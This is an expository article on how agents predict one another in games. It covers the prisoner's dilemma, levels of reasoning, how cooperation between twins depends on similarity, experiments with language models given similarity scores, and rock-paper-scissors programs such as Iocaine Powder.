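# When It Pays to Model What Another Agent Thinks of Your Reasoning

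## Three ways to predict a counterpart

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each agent's outcome depends on what other agents choose. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs, and each has a reason to predict the others. An agent can look at what its counterpart has done in the past, reason from how closely she resembles it, or consider what she believes about its way of deciding and how that belief will affect her choice. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied these methods, often under conflicting names.

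### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of this work uses one small game. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) recounts. Each of two players chooses, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. A player who defects on a cooperator gets the temptation payoff, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S. Two cooperators get the reward, R, and two defectors the punishment, P. Any numbers with T > R > P > S will do. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 the game looks like this, the agent's payoff standing before its counterpart's:

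| | She cooperates | She defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the counterpart cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the counterpart defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the agent more in both cases, yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, suggest viewing Nash equilibrium as an equilibrium in beliefs, in which every player chooses rationally and has correct beliefs about the others' strategies.

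In this game, predicting only what the other player will do doesn't help the agent, because defection is the best reply to anything she does. A prediction can help only if it also covers how her act would change with something about the agent itself, which requires knowing her policy.

A policy is an agent's whole rule for choosing, covering every situation it might face. Game theorists usually call it a strategy. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of "grim trigger" in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player cooperates until someone defects, and defects from then on. Against a steady cooperator, this policy produces the same acts as always cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a smaller example, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The second player then has four possible policies: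 always cooperate, always defect, copy the first move, or do the opposite. If the first player cooperates, "always cooperate" and "copy" both give each player 3 points. The two policies differ only if the first player defects, which earns that player 5 points against "always cooperate" and 1 against "copy".

### Records, resemblance and beliefs

*Record-based prediction* means forecasting what an agent will do from what it has done before. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the observed history and returns a prediction. Its classic example is fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which each player assumes the other chooses moves with the same frequencies as in the past. If the other player has cooperated in 18 of 20 rounds, the forecast is a 90 per cent chance of cooperation.

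The method needs repeated observation, and it works to the extent that the future resembles the past. It can also leave errors that more data of the same kind will not correct. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) studies players whose beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play but may be wrong about situations that never come up. Such players can repeat the game forever without observing anything that contradicts their mistakes. For example, a partner who has met only cooperators, and has always cooperated, has given no evidence of what she would do if she expected a defection.

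*Behavioural correlation* is a statistical link between two agents' choices, which makes an agent's own choice evidence about the other's. An agent can infer this link without any history of the other's play, even for a single meeting with a stranger. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, name two ways the link can arise. The agents may share an origin, as AI systems do when they run on the same base model and organisms do when they share genes, or they may have separately reached similar solutions to a similar task. People also seem to predict others' choices from their own. In experiments by Orbell and Dawes, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players could opt out of a prisoner's dilemma. The evidence suggested that those who expected cooperation were relying on their own tendency to cooperate rather than on special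 insight into their opponents' characters.

It is easy to run records and correlation together, since both are statistical. The difference shows in what happens to the forecast while the agent is making up its mind. A forecast from her record stays the same whether the agent is leaning towards cooperation or defection. With correlation it moves: the more the agent inclines to cooperate, the likelier it should think her cooperation. (Whether that is a good reason to cooperate is an old dispute among decision theorists.)

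*Second-order modelling*, or policy introspection, means working out what another agent believes about one's own policy and taking that into account when choosing. A second-order belief is a belief about what another agent believes about oneself. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (Liu and Ziegler, 2025) uses the term slightly more broadly, with first-order beliefs concerning the other players' actions and second-order beliefs concerning their beliefs as well. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent cannot predict others accurately without second-order modelling, because the others are forming beliefs about it, and that it must therefore see itself as part of the world they are trying to predict.

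Second-order modelling requires more knowledge than noticing that two agents are alike. Two copies of a program may make the same choice even if neither models the other. In second-order modelling, the counterpart acts on what she believes about the agent's reasoning, even if she is mistaken. To predict her, the agent therefore has to know something about what she has seen, what she concludes from it, and how she acts on that conclusion.

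*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses "policy introspection" in a second sense, to mean a language model's ability to form accurate beliefs about its own policy. An example is predicting the fifth word of an answer it hasn't written yet. An agent could do this perfectly without knowing what anyone else expects of it.

### Levels of reasoning

If the agent can think about what its counterpart expects, she can think about what it expects, and so on with no obvious end. Researchers number these steps as levels. A level-0 agent predicts its counterpart from her record. A level-1 agent assumes that she is level 0 and is predicting it from its own record, so this is the first level that uses second-order beliefs. A level-2 agent assumes that she is at most level 1, and higher levels continue in the same way.

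*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013), which uses simulations to compare agents of different levels, illustrates the steps with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose both players have mostly played paper. A level-0 agent expects its opponent to play paper again, so it plays scissors. A level-1 agent reasons that she has seen it play paper and will therefore play scissors, so it plays rock. A level-2 agent supposes that she reasons at level 1. She will then expect it to play scissors against her paper and will play rock, so it plays paper.

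The levels are easy to confuse because papers number them differently. De Weerd and colleagues use the terms zero-order, first-order and second-order "theory of mind", the psychologists' term for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Their numbers match the levels above, but their "first-order" agent already holds a belief about what its opponent expects it to play, which Liu and Ziegler would call a second-order belief. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start counting one step earlier in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*. Their ToM-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment, their ToM-1 agent predicts the partner's action, and only their ToM-2 agent considers what the partner predicts it will do.

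Economists who use "level-k" models also start earlier, with a strategically naive level 0 player. Crawford and colleagues report that researchers usually assume this player chooses at random, with every option equally likely. Level 1 plays the best reply to level 0, and level 2 plays the best reply to level 1. The forum post *My take on higher-order game theory* instead describes a zeroth-order agent that predicts nothing and picks the option with the best worst case.

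| What the agent does | Reasoning level | de Weerd and colleagues | Mu and colleagues | Level-k models | *My take on higher-order game theory* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without predicting the other | none | none | ToM-0 | level 0 | zeroth order |
| Predicts her, but not by way of her beliefs about it | 0 | zero-order | ToM-1 | level 1 | first order |
| Works out what she expects of it | 1 | first-order | ToM-2 | level 2 | second order |

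The rows match only roughly. For example, the economists' level-1 player does not consult a record, because their models mostly concern games that people are playing for the first time. But being off by one level can matter a lot. Mu and colleagues had pairs of language-model agents play a repeated game in which both score only when they pick different options. A ToM-1 agent scored the maximum of 75 points with a ToM-0 or ToM-2 partner, but zero with another ToM-1 agent.

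The word "level" is also ambiguous in a way that renumbering does not fix. An agent may stop after one step because it cannot take another, or because it believes its opponents do not reason far enough to make another step worthwhile. Liu and Ziegler point out that the usual level-k models do not separate these two cases, although an agent of the second kind would presumably reason further once it learned that it was facing an opponent that reasons further than it had assumed.

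### What it is worth to know a partner's type

A small calculation shows how second-order modelling could help. An agent is about to play the prisoner's dilemma once, with a partner who has cooperated every time anyone has watched, always with people who cooperated too. She could be either of two kinds of partner. With probability q, she is a *conditional cooperator*, who correctly predicts the agent's choice and cooperates only if she expects the agent to cooperate. With probability 1 − q, she cooperates whatever she predicts. Both kinds were certain to produce her record, so by Bayes' rule seeing it leaves q unchanged.

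Cooperating earns 3 from either kind. Defecting earns 5 from the unconditional cooperator and 1 from the conditional one, who has seen it coming, so on average it earns

5(1 − q) + 1q = 5 − 4q.

The two options are equally good at q = 1/2. An agent that knows only q should defect below that point and cooperate above it.

Now let the agent find out which kind of partner it has, by working out what she believes about its policy and whether the belief makes any difference to her. It will cooperate with the conditional cooperator, for 3, and defect on the other, for 5. The average is

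3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q.

The value of the knowledge is the difference between this and the better of the two uninformed options. It equals 2q for q up to 1/2 and 2 − 2q for larger q.

| q | Cooperate | Defect | Know her type | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The peak is 1 point and occurs where the agent is most unsure what to do. At either end, the agent has nothing left to find out. In general, the peak depends on the payoffs and equals (T − R)(R − P)/(T − P). With the slightly different payoffs that Conitzer and Oesterheld use (4, 3, 1 and 0), the peak is two thirds of a point, at q = 1/3.

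These figures assume that the uninformed agent knows q. A cruder agent might take its partner's record at face value, conclude that she always cooperates, and defect. It would earn 5 − 4q at every q, and the informed agent's lead over it would keep growing as 2q, reaching 2 points when every partner is conditional.

Anything the informed agent earns above 3 comes from exploitation, which means gaining at another's expense because her policy is predictable. It takes 5 from the unconditional cooperator and leaves her with 0. An agent unwilling to do this would cooperate with both kinds of partner, earn 3 every time, and have no use for knowing which was which. The effect on partners depends on q. Below q = 1/2, the uninformed agent would defect on everybody, so conditional cooperators avoid a mutual defection when the agent is informed. Above q = 1/2, the uninformed agent would cooperate with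 everybody, so the knowledge changes the outcome only for unconditional cooperators, who get 0 instead of 3.

Philosophers have argued over this choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two designs for agents that can see each other's policies, for example by reading each other's code. The first, which follows David Gauthier, cooperates with anyone who would cooperate in return, so it gets 3 from an unconditional cooperator. The second, Peter Danielson's "reciprocal cooperation", also requires that the partner would defect if the agent defected. An unconditional cooperator would not, so Danielson's agent defects against her and gets 5.

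The example assumes that the conditional cooperator predicts perfectly and that the players meet only once. If she is right only with probability a, cooperating with her earns 3a and defecting earns 5 − 4a. Below a = 5/7, or about 71 per cent, the agent should defect against both kinds of player, so it gains nothing by telling them apart. With only one meeting, nobody can hold a defection against the agent later, and the agent cannot test her with a trial defection and use the result next time.

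The same three questions apply to every case that follows. How well would an agent do by relying on the other's record, or on a correlation between their choices? How well does it do by modelling what the other believes about the agent's own policy? What in the situation explains the difference in results?

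## Two similar agents in a single prisoner's dilemma

The conditional cooperator in the last example forecast the agent's choice and acted on the forecast. A partner can also make the same choice as the agent without forecasting it, because the two reason alike. The usual illustration is a pair of twins. In Alignment Forum's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, the twins know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, but they choose in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, that twin receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing.

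### How much similarity is enough

Suppose the twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability p, whichever choice that is. An agent that cooperates gets R with probability p and S otherwise. An agent that defects gets P with probability p and T otherwise. Cooperation therefore has the higher expected payoff when

pR + (1 − p)S > pP + (1 − p)T,

which rearranges to

p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

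With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At p = 0.9, cooperating earns 2.7 on average and defecting earns 1.4. For the twins playing for a million dollars, the threshold is only 50.05 per cent, because defecting adds just $1,000 while the other's cooperation is worth $1,000,000.

Cooperating with a conditional cooperator was worthwhile only if her predictions reached the same accuracy, 5/7. The calculation is the same for a twin, although a twin need not have any beliefs about the agent.

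A high rate of agreement does not by itself make cooperating the better choice. Two unrelated agents that each defect 95 per cent of the time agree in 90.5 per cent of their games, nearly always because both defect. When one of them cooperates, the chance that the other cooperates is still 5 per cent, so cooperating earns 0.15 on average and defecting earns 1.2. Cooperating does better only when 3x > 1 + 4y, where x is the chance that the other agent cooperates if the first cooperates, and y is the chance that it cooperates if the first defects.

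### News and causes

All of this treats the agent's choice as evidence about the twin's, which is how *evidential decision theory* treats it. Under that theory, as Meulemans and colleagues explain it, the agent should choose the act it would most like to learn it had performed. Douglas Hofstadter recommended the same choice in this game and called the reasoning "superrationality". Players who know that they reason alike know that they will choose alike, so they need only compare the 3 points each gets if both cooperate with the 1 point each gets if both defect.

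*Causal decision theory*, which the philosopher David Lewis helped to develop, evaluates an act only by what it causes. The agent's choice in one room doesn't affect its twin's choice in another, so a causal theorist still accepts the dominance argument when the players are alike. Lewis accepted it even for exact twins.

Evidential theorists can point out that pairs who reason their way get 3 points each, while pairs of causal reasoners get 1 each. Causal theorists reply that this compares two kinds of people, and the players are not choosing which kind to be. Given what her twin did, each cooperator would have got more by defecting. Functional decision theory, a newer position from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also recommends cooperating. It holds that the twins are running the same computation, so each should choose as if setting its output for both. Philosophers have not settled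 the matter, and only agents that accept some non-causal way of reasoning can gain the 2 points that correlation can add here.

### An agent that knows its own inclination

The evidential case for cooperating depends on what the agent does not yet know about itself. The "tickle defence", an argument that philosophers first used to defend evidential theory, makes this a problem. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential theory seems to advise against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the gene. Its defenders answer that the gene works through a craving, or tickle, which the smoker can feel. Once she has felt it, smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene.

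In the twin dilemma, the same argument removes the reason to cooperate. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note on a forum, analyzes this problem for language models. Two copies of a model with the same weights and prompt have the same probability of cooperating, but each draws its own answer at random. An agent learns about this shared probability from its own choice only if it doesn't already know the probability exactly. The calculations that follow use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

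| What the agent knows about its rate of cooperation | Chance the twin cooperates if it cooperates | Chance the twin cooperates if it defects | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0 or 100 per cent, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Extreme rates are likelier than middling ones (the Jeffreys prior) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Every rate is equally likely | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 | 2.33 |
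| As above, but it has since cooperated in 8 of 10 trial runs | 0.77 | 0.69 | 2.31 | 3.77 |
| It is exactly 75 per cent | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 4 |

Examining its own reasoning weakens the correlation between an evidential agent's choice and its twin's. After only ten trial runs, the agent should expect a much higher payoff from defecting than from cooperating. It benefits from defecting if it alone has run the trials, but if the twin has run the same trials and draws the same conclusion, both defect and get 1.

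One reply is that the trials measured how often the agent cooperates when it does not know their result. Once it knows the result, it has a new decision to make in light of it, and so does a twin who has run the same trials. The old rate does not show what either will decide, so the agent's choice is again evidence about the twin's. The agent would lose that evidence completely only if it knew its rate of cooperation after all reflection, including reflection on the rate itself, and by then it would have little left to decide.

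The reply is weaker when the twin has not introspected, because the two agents are then in different situations. It also doesn't apply to any part of the choice that comes from independent random draws.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues base their theory on agents that remain uncertain about themselves. An ordinary Bayesian learner has hypotheses about its environment that don't cover its own policy. An *embedded* agent has hypotheses about whole "universes" that include itself, so it predicts its own actions as well as its other observations. Its beliefs about itself and others can then be linked, so deciding to cooperate can raise its estimate that a similar partner will cooperate.

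In a toy version, the agent thinks that with probability w its partner runs the same program and will make the same choice, and that otherwise the partner is unrelated and cooperates half the time. The expected payoff is 3w + 1.5(1 − w) for cooperating and w + 3(1 − w) for defecting, so the agent should cooperate when w exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. At that threshold, the probability p that both make the same choice is 5/7, as before, because an unrelated partner also matches the agent half the time.

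Meulemans and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor to explain where w would come from. A universe in which two agents share a program has a shorter description than one in which they have separate programs, so a prior that favours short descriptions favours similarity. They prove that such a prior always creates some link between the agent's policy and its environment, but the link may still be far too weak to justify cooperating in a particular game.

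They also replace Nash equilibrium with an *embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best one given the true similarities between the agents. In the *subjective* version, each policy is the best one given what that agent believes about those similarities. Their agents provably come close to the subjective version if the true universe is among their initial hypotheses. Like players in a self-confirming equilibrium, the agents may still be wrong about what would have happened if they had acted differently.

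### Cooperation through a similarity signal

Agents could instead receive a measure of their similarity. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study a game in which two principals each submit a policy to play for them. Before choosing, each policy receives a possibly noisy number measuring how differently the two policies make this decision. This reveals much less than letting programs read each other's code.

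In the simplest case, a policy consists of a threshold. Each policy receives a number equal to the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus its own random noise between 0 and 1. It cooperates if the number is at or below its threshold and defects otherwise. If both principals submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, so neither number exceeds 1 and both policies always cooperate.

Suppose one principal tries to cheat by submitting a threshold of 0.9. The gap is 0.1, so the numbers run from 0.1 to 1.1. Her policy defects when its number is above 0.9, or 20 per cent of the time, and the other policy defects 10 per cent of the time. With the payoffs in the paper's example (4, 3, 1 and 0), she gains 1 point for each of her own defections and loses 3 for each of the other's, so her average falls from 3 to 2.9. No other threshold gives her an average above 3, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

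The result depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same cheat would raise her average to 3.08, so cooperation would need a signal that made the other policy react more strongly.

A causal decision theorist can accept this kind of cooperation because the principal's choice of policy affects the number that the other policy receives. This number has the same role as the conditional cooperator's belief about the agent's policy, but it carries far less information.

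Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, an equilibrium can produce any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could guarantee herself against an opponent trying to minimize her payoff. Players with full access to each other's code can reach the same range of outcomes. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, and neural networks that started from random settings and took turns learning the best reply to each other generally ended up defecting. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies reached partial cooperation.

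### Telling language models how alike they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models in a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each model in the prompt that the other agent's decision-making was X per cent similar to its own, and that the other agent could see this too. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and collected ten decisions at each step.

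When similarity was not mentioned, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) never cooperated at a similarity score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 but went back to defecting at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

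The right threshold for switching from defection to cooperation depends on what "X per cent similar" means. If X is the chance that the two agents make the same choice, the formula above gives a threshold of 75 per cent for these payoffs. If X is the chance that the other agent copies the model's choice, and it otherwise acts independently, the threshold is 50 per cent. In their written reasoning, the models mostly assumed that the other agent would copy with probability X and otherwise defect. In a few cases, a model assumed that an agent that didn't copy would make the opposite choice, which gives the 75 per cent threshold.

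Several models seem to weigh payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit that a cooperator gives the other player, the copying threshold fell to 20 per cent in one version and 10 per cent in another. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the score reached 10 to 30 per cent. They cited their own payoff at every score and seldom mentioned the players' joint welfare. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of traces.

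The agents that defected also used similarity in their reasoning. An agent can know that both players will make the same choice without knowing whether they will cooperate or defect. At a score of 100, Claude Haiku reasoned that the other player would also notice that defection dominates, so both would defect.

The prompt's wording affected cooperation more than it should have. When the prompt described the same scores as percentages of *difference*, Gemma stopped cooperating unless the difference was zero. Adding a third player also sharply reduced cooperation for most models, although the researchers' formula gives the same 50 per cent threshold for their three-player game.

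In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that a model does not need to think it is playing itself to cooperate. The models cooperated as much with a "correlated stranger" as with a correlated copy. Their apparent self-recognition came from inferring that the other player's policy was correlated with their own. From a record of 5 to 10 calibration scenarios per model, a simple method accounted for about half the variance in the models' behaviour in new scenarios.

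In Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, the agents infer their similarity from a history of playing each other, or from how both have played against the same third parties, instead of receiving a score. Agents that planned ahead consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas, which the researchers explain with the embedded-agent theory. Because these agents see whole histories, they could also be learning more about their partner than how similar it is. To rule that out, Kundu and colleagues showed their players only a score.

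### Training that teaches defection

A model's willingness to cooperate with its twin can change in training. The experimenters behind *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of the dilemma, such as two market stalls setting prices, in which the other player was always another instance of the model. Mutual cooperation paid 1 point and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. (Some versions offered the defector 10.)

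For each prompt they sampled 16 answers, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If 90 per cent of answers cooperate, a cooperating answer averages 0.8 points and a defecting one 1.8. Defection therefore becomes more common, even though the group's average falls towards zero as it spreads. The scoring compares acts while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed, as causal decision theory does. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues had already proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that a broad class of learning algorithms can settle only on causal-style policies when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its act.

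The training had surprisingly broad effects. After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and only 2 changed the other way. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples.

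The experimenters chose a simple set-up that would show the effect with few resources, and they expect the pressure to be weaker in ordinary multi-agent training. Rewarding a team for its total score would favour mutual cooperation instead. Stronger models have so far leaned away from causal decision theory. When asked for their favourite decision theory, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory all 100 times.

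### What models know about themselves

The tickle defence applies only to agents that know their own inclinations, and language models seem to know little about theirs. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to forecast their own behaviour on nine evaluations, which measured things like how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their forecasts had a correlation of only 0.27 with their own behaviour, against 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. The forecasts were just as good when the models were asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do.

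The evaluations did not include a prisoner's dilemma. If the result carries over to that game, a model can still learn something about its twin from its own choice, because it did not know its own inclination beforehand. But a model that cannot tell what sets it apart from other models will also struggle to tell which of them share its policy. When given a model's past results, a separate model predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did with the same results (correlations of 0.28 and 0.19).

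Kundu and colleagues found that models overestimate how similar they are to each other. On a very hard academic exam, the models' answers agreed so little that, when given the measured agreement as their similarity score, they defected almost every time. Their average payoff was 1.02, barely above the 1 point for mutual defection. When they instead read each other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores, and their average payoff rose to 1.62 because both sides made the same overestimate.

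### When similarity misleads

An agent playing against an exact twin can earn 3 points by relying on the correlation between their choices. Second-order modelling can't improve on this, because the twin will also think of any clever defection the agent thinks of. It becomes useful when the two are only partly alike or only seem alike.

A partner may fake similarity. Kundu and colleagues told models that a similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, and Gemini and Claude Haiku still cooperated because of it. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the score as noise, but when it was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. Suppose a fraction f of apparently similar partners are impostors who always defect, and the rest are true twins. Cooperating earns 3(1 − f) and defecting earns 1, so an evidential agent should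 cooperate until two thirds of its partners are impostors. Each impostor earns 5 points against every cooperator it meets, which gives other agents a reason to become impostors too. An agent that works out that its partner is counting on it to trust the score can defect and get 1 instead of 0.

When identical agents have different roles, one agent's choice may no longer be evidence about the other's. Suppose the twins move one after the other, and the second sees the first's move. If the first has cooperated, the second learns nothing about the first from its own choice, so under both evidential and causal decision theory it should defect and take 5 points rather than 3. The first twin can predict this by asking what it would do in the second's place, so it defects, and both get 1.

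Unequal payoffs have a similar effect. At p = 0.8, an agent with the usual payoffs should cooperate, because it expects 2.4 points from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting. But if its partner would get 20 points for defecting alone, by the same reasoning she should defect, because she expects 4.8 points from defecting and 2.4 from cooperating. The agent was then wrong to assume that she would match its choice 80 per cent of the time. Kundu and colleagues' equilibrium concept covers only symmetric games, where this problem does not arise.

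Finally, two agents may agree about nearly everything except the choice at hand. Blandfort and Pawar found that the average behaviour of other models predicted very well which subjects a model would find hard, with a correlation of 0.83, but did not help predict when it would break the rules in one set of simulated customer-service tasks. The versions of Kimi K2.6 before and after its training are an extreme case. Based on the changes the experimenters list, they agree on 103 of the 130 questions about decision theory, or 79 per cent, which is above the 5/7 threshold. If the original Kimi used this figure as p, it would cooperate with its retrained copy, which has learned to defect. The original would get nothing and the copy would get 5.

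## Rock-paper-scissors between learning programs

In September 1999 Darse Billings, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, ran a competition for programs that play rock-paper-scissors. Each program played every other for 1,000 rounds, gaining a point for each win and losing one for each loss. Similarity, which could support cooperation between twins, is worthless in this game because one player's gain is the other's loss, and two programs that always make the same move tie every round. Entrants had to predict their opponents "even while they're trying to do the same to you", as Billings (1999) wrote in *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, a newsgroup discussion of the rules.

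The winner was Iocaine Powder, by Dan Egnor. Iocaine is the poison in the film *The Princess Bride*, in which a Sicilian tries to work out which of two goblets his opponent has poisoned by asking what the opponent expects him to think. Bédard-Couture and Kharma explain in *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* that the program's method is therefore called "Sicilian reasoning".

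### Six replies from one predictor

Iocaine Powder starts with an ordinary predictor, which can be any rule that guesses the next move in a sequence. For example, the rule might find the last time the most recent moves occurred in the same order, and guess the move that followed them then.

Suppose this predictor looks at the opponent's past moves and guesses that she will play rock. The program then considers three replies:

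- Paper, which beats rock.
- Rock. If she expects paper, she will play scissors, and rock beats scissors.
- Scissors. If she expects rock, she will play paper, and scissors beats paper.

If she expects scissors, she will play rock, and the program is back to paper, so three replies cover any number of further steps. If rock, paper and scissors are numbered 0, 1 and 2, each move loses to the next one up, and scissors loses to rock. When the predictor guesses move x, the simple reply is x + 1. Each time the program allows for one more step of anticipation by the opponent, its reply goes up by 2. After three steps it has gone up by 6, which is two full turns around the cycle, so the replies repeat.

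The program also applies the predictor to its own past moves, as the opponent might. If the predictor guesses that the program will play rock, an opponent using it would play paper, so the program should play scissors. This reply also has two rotations, which makes six candidates for each predictor. The three that start from the opponent's moves correspond to reasoning levels 0, 2 and 4, and the three that start from the program's own moves to levels 1, 3 and 5. Level 6 gives the same move as level 0.

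The program keeps a running score of how each candidate would have done in the rounds so far and follows the one with the best score. It uses a second layer of scoring to choose how much of the past to count, because an opponent may have just changed methods. Second-order modelling supplies some of the candidates, but because the program chooses among them by score, it never has to deduce how deeply its opponent reasons.

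Egnor (2000) described Iocaine Powder in the *ICGA Journal*, and its source code was public. Most entrants in the second competition, in July 2000, borrowed from it, but it still came third, according to the International Computer Games Association's reference page *Roshambo*. The winner, Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg, appears to use the same idea. In 2019, Bédard-Couture and Kharma found that a program closely related to Iocaine Powder ranked second on the leading online scoreboard.

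### Random play as a defence

A program that picks each move at random with equal probability scores zero on average against every opponent. Whatever the opponent plays, she wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third, so even a perfect model of the program's policy doesn't help her. But the program also only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, while a simple predictor can win almost a point a round against that opponent.

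To exploit an opponent, a program has to depart from random play, which makes it exploitable too. Suppose it plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. On average, it gains 0.25 points a round against an opponent who always plays rock, but loses 0.25 a round to one who notices the shift and plays scissors.

Billings described this as the difference between "optimal" and "maximal" play. He refused to accept a purely random entry and told entrants that it would only finish in the middle of the field, because it could not take points from the weaker programs. Billings later wrote that the competition included a standard set of simple "dummy bots", which offered plenty of points to programs that could exploit them.

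Random play is also only as safe as its source of randomness. One programmer, Tim Dierks, submitted an entry called Nostradamus that reverse-engineered the competition's random number generator and won every round against the random player. Billings congratulated him and kept the program out of the official event. (People, who have no such generator, find it hard to play randomly at all.)

Many strong programs use random play as a fallback. Iocaine Powder switches to it when its predictions are losing. Bédard-Couture and Kharma's evolutionary program plays randomly for the first hundred rounds, and again whenever the running accuracy of its best set of rules falls below 75 per cent. It came second in a small field of leading programs.

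### A model with adjustable depth

Entries in a competition differ in too many ways for the results to show how much each level of reasoning is worth. De Weerd and colleagues instead simulated agents that differ only in reasoning level and learning speed.

Each agent has a separate set of beliefs for its own level and for every level below it. For each level above 0, the agent also has a confidence between 0 and 1, which sets the weight of that level's prediction. The learning speed λ, also between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the latest round.

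In the paper's worked example, a level-2 agent with a learning speed of 0.6 plays one round. The table gives its beliefs as probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, in that order.

| Belief | Before the round | Confidence before | After the round | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she will play (level 0) | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | – | 0.20, 0.72, 0.08 | – |
| What she expects it to play (level 1) | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.16, 0.20, 0.64 | 0.96 |
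| What she thinks it expects her to play (level 2) | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.12, 0.72, 0.16 | 0.10 |

The agent chooses its move as follows:

1. From her record alone, it would expect −0.1 points from rock, 0.3 from paper and −0.2 from scissors. A level-0 agent would stop here and play paper.
2. It then puts itself in her place. Given what she seems to expect of it, rock would earn her −0.4, paper 0.3 and scissors 0.1, so it predicts that she will play paper.
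3. It has 0.9 confidence in this prediction. It therefore multiplies the probabilities from her record by 0.1 and adds 0.9 to paper, which gives 0.05, 0.93 and 0.02.
4. Next it supposes that she reasons at level 1. She would then think that it is about to play rock, and her best reply would again be paper. The agent has only 0.1 confidence in this level, so the probability of paper rises only from 0.93 to 0.937.
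5. Scissors now has an expected payoff of 0.892, far above the other moves, so the agent plays scissors.

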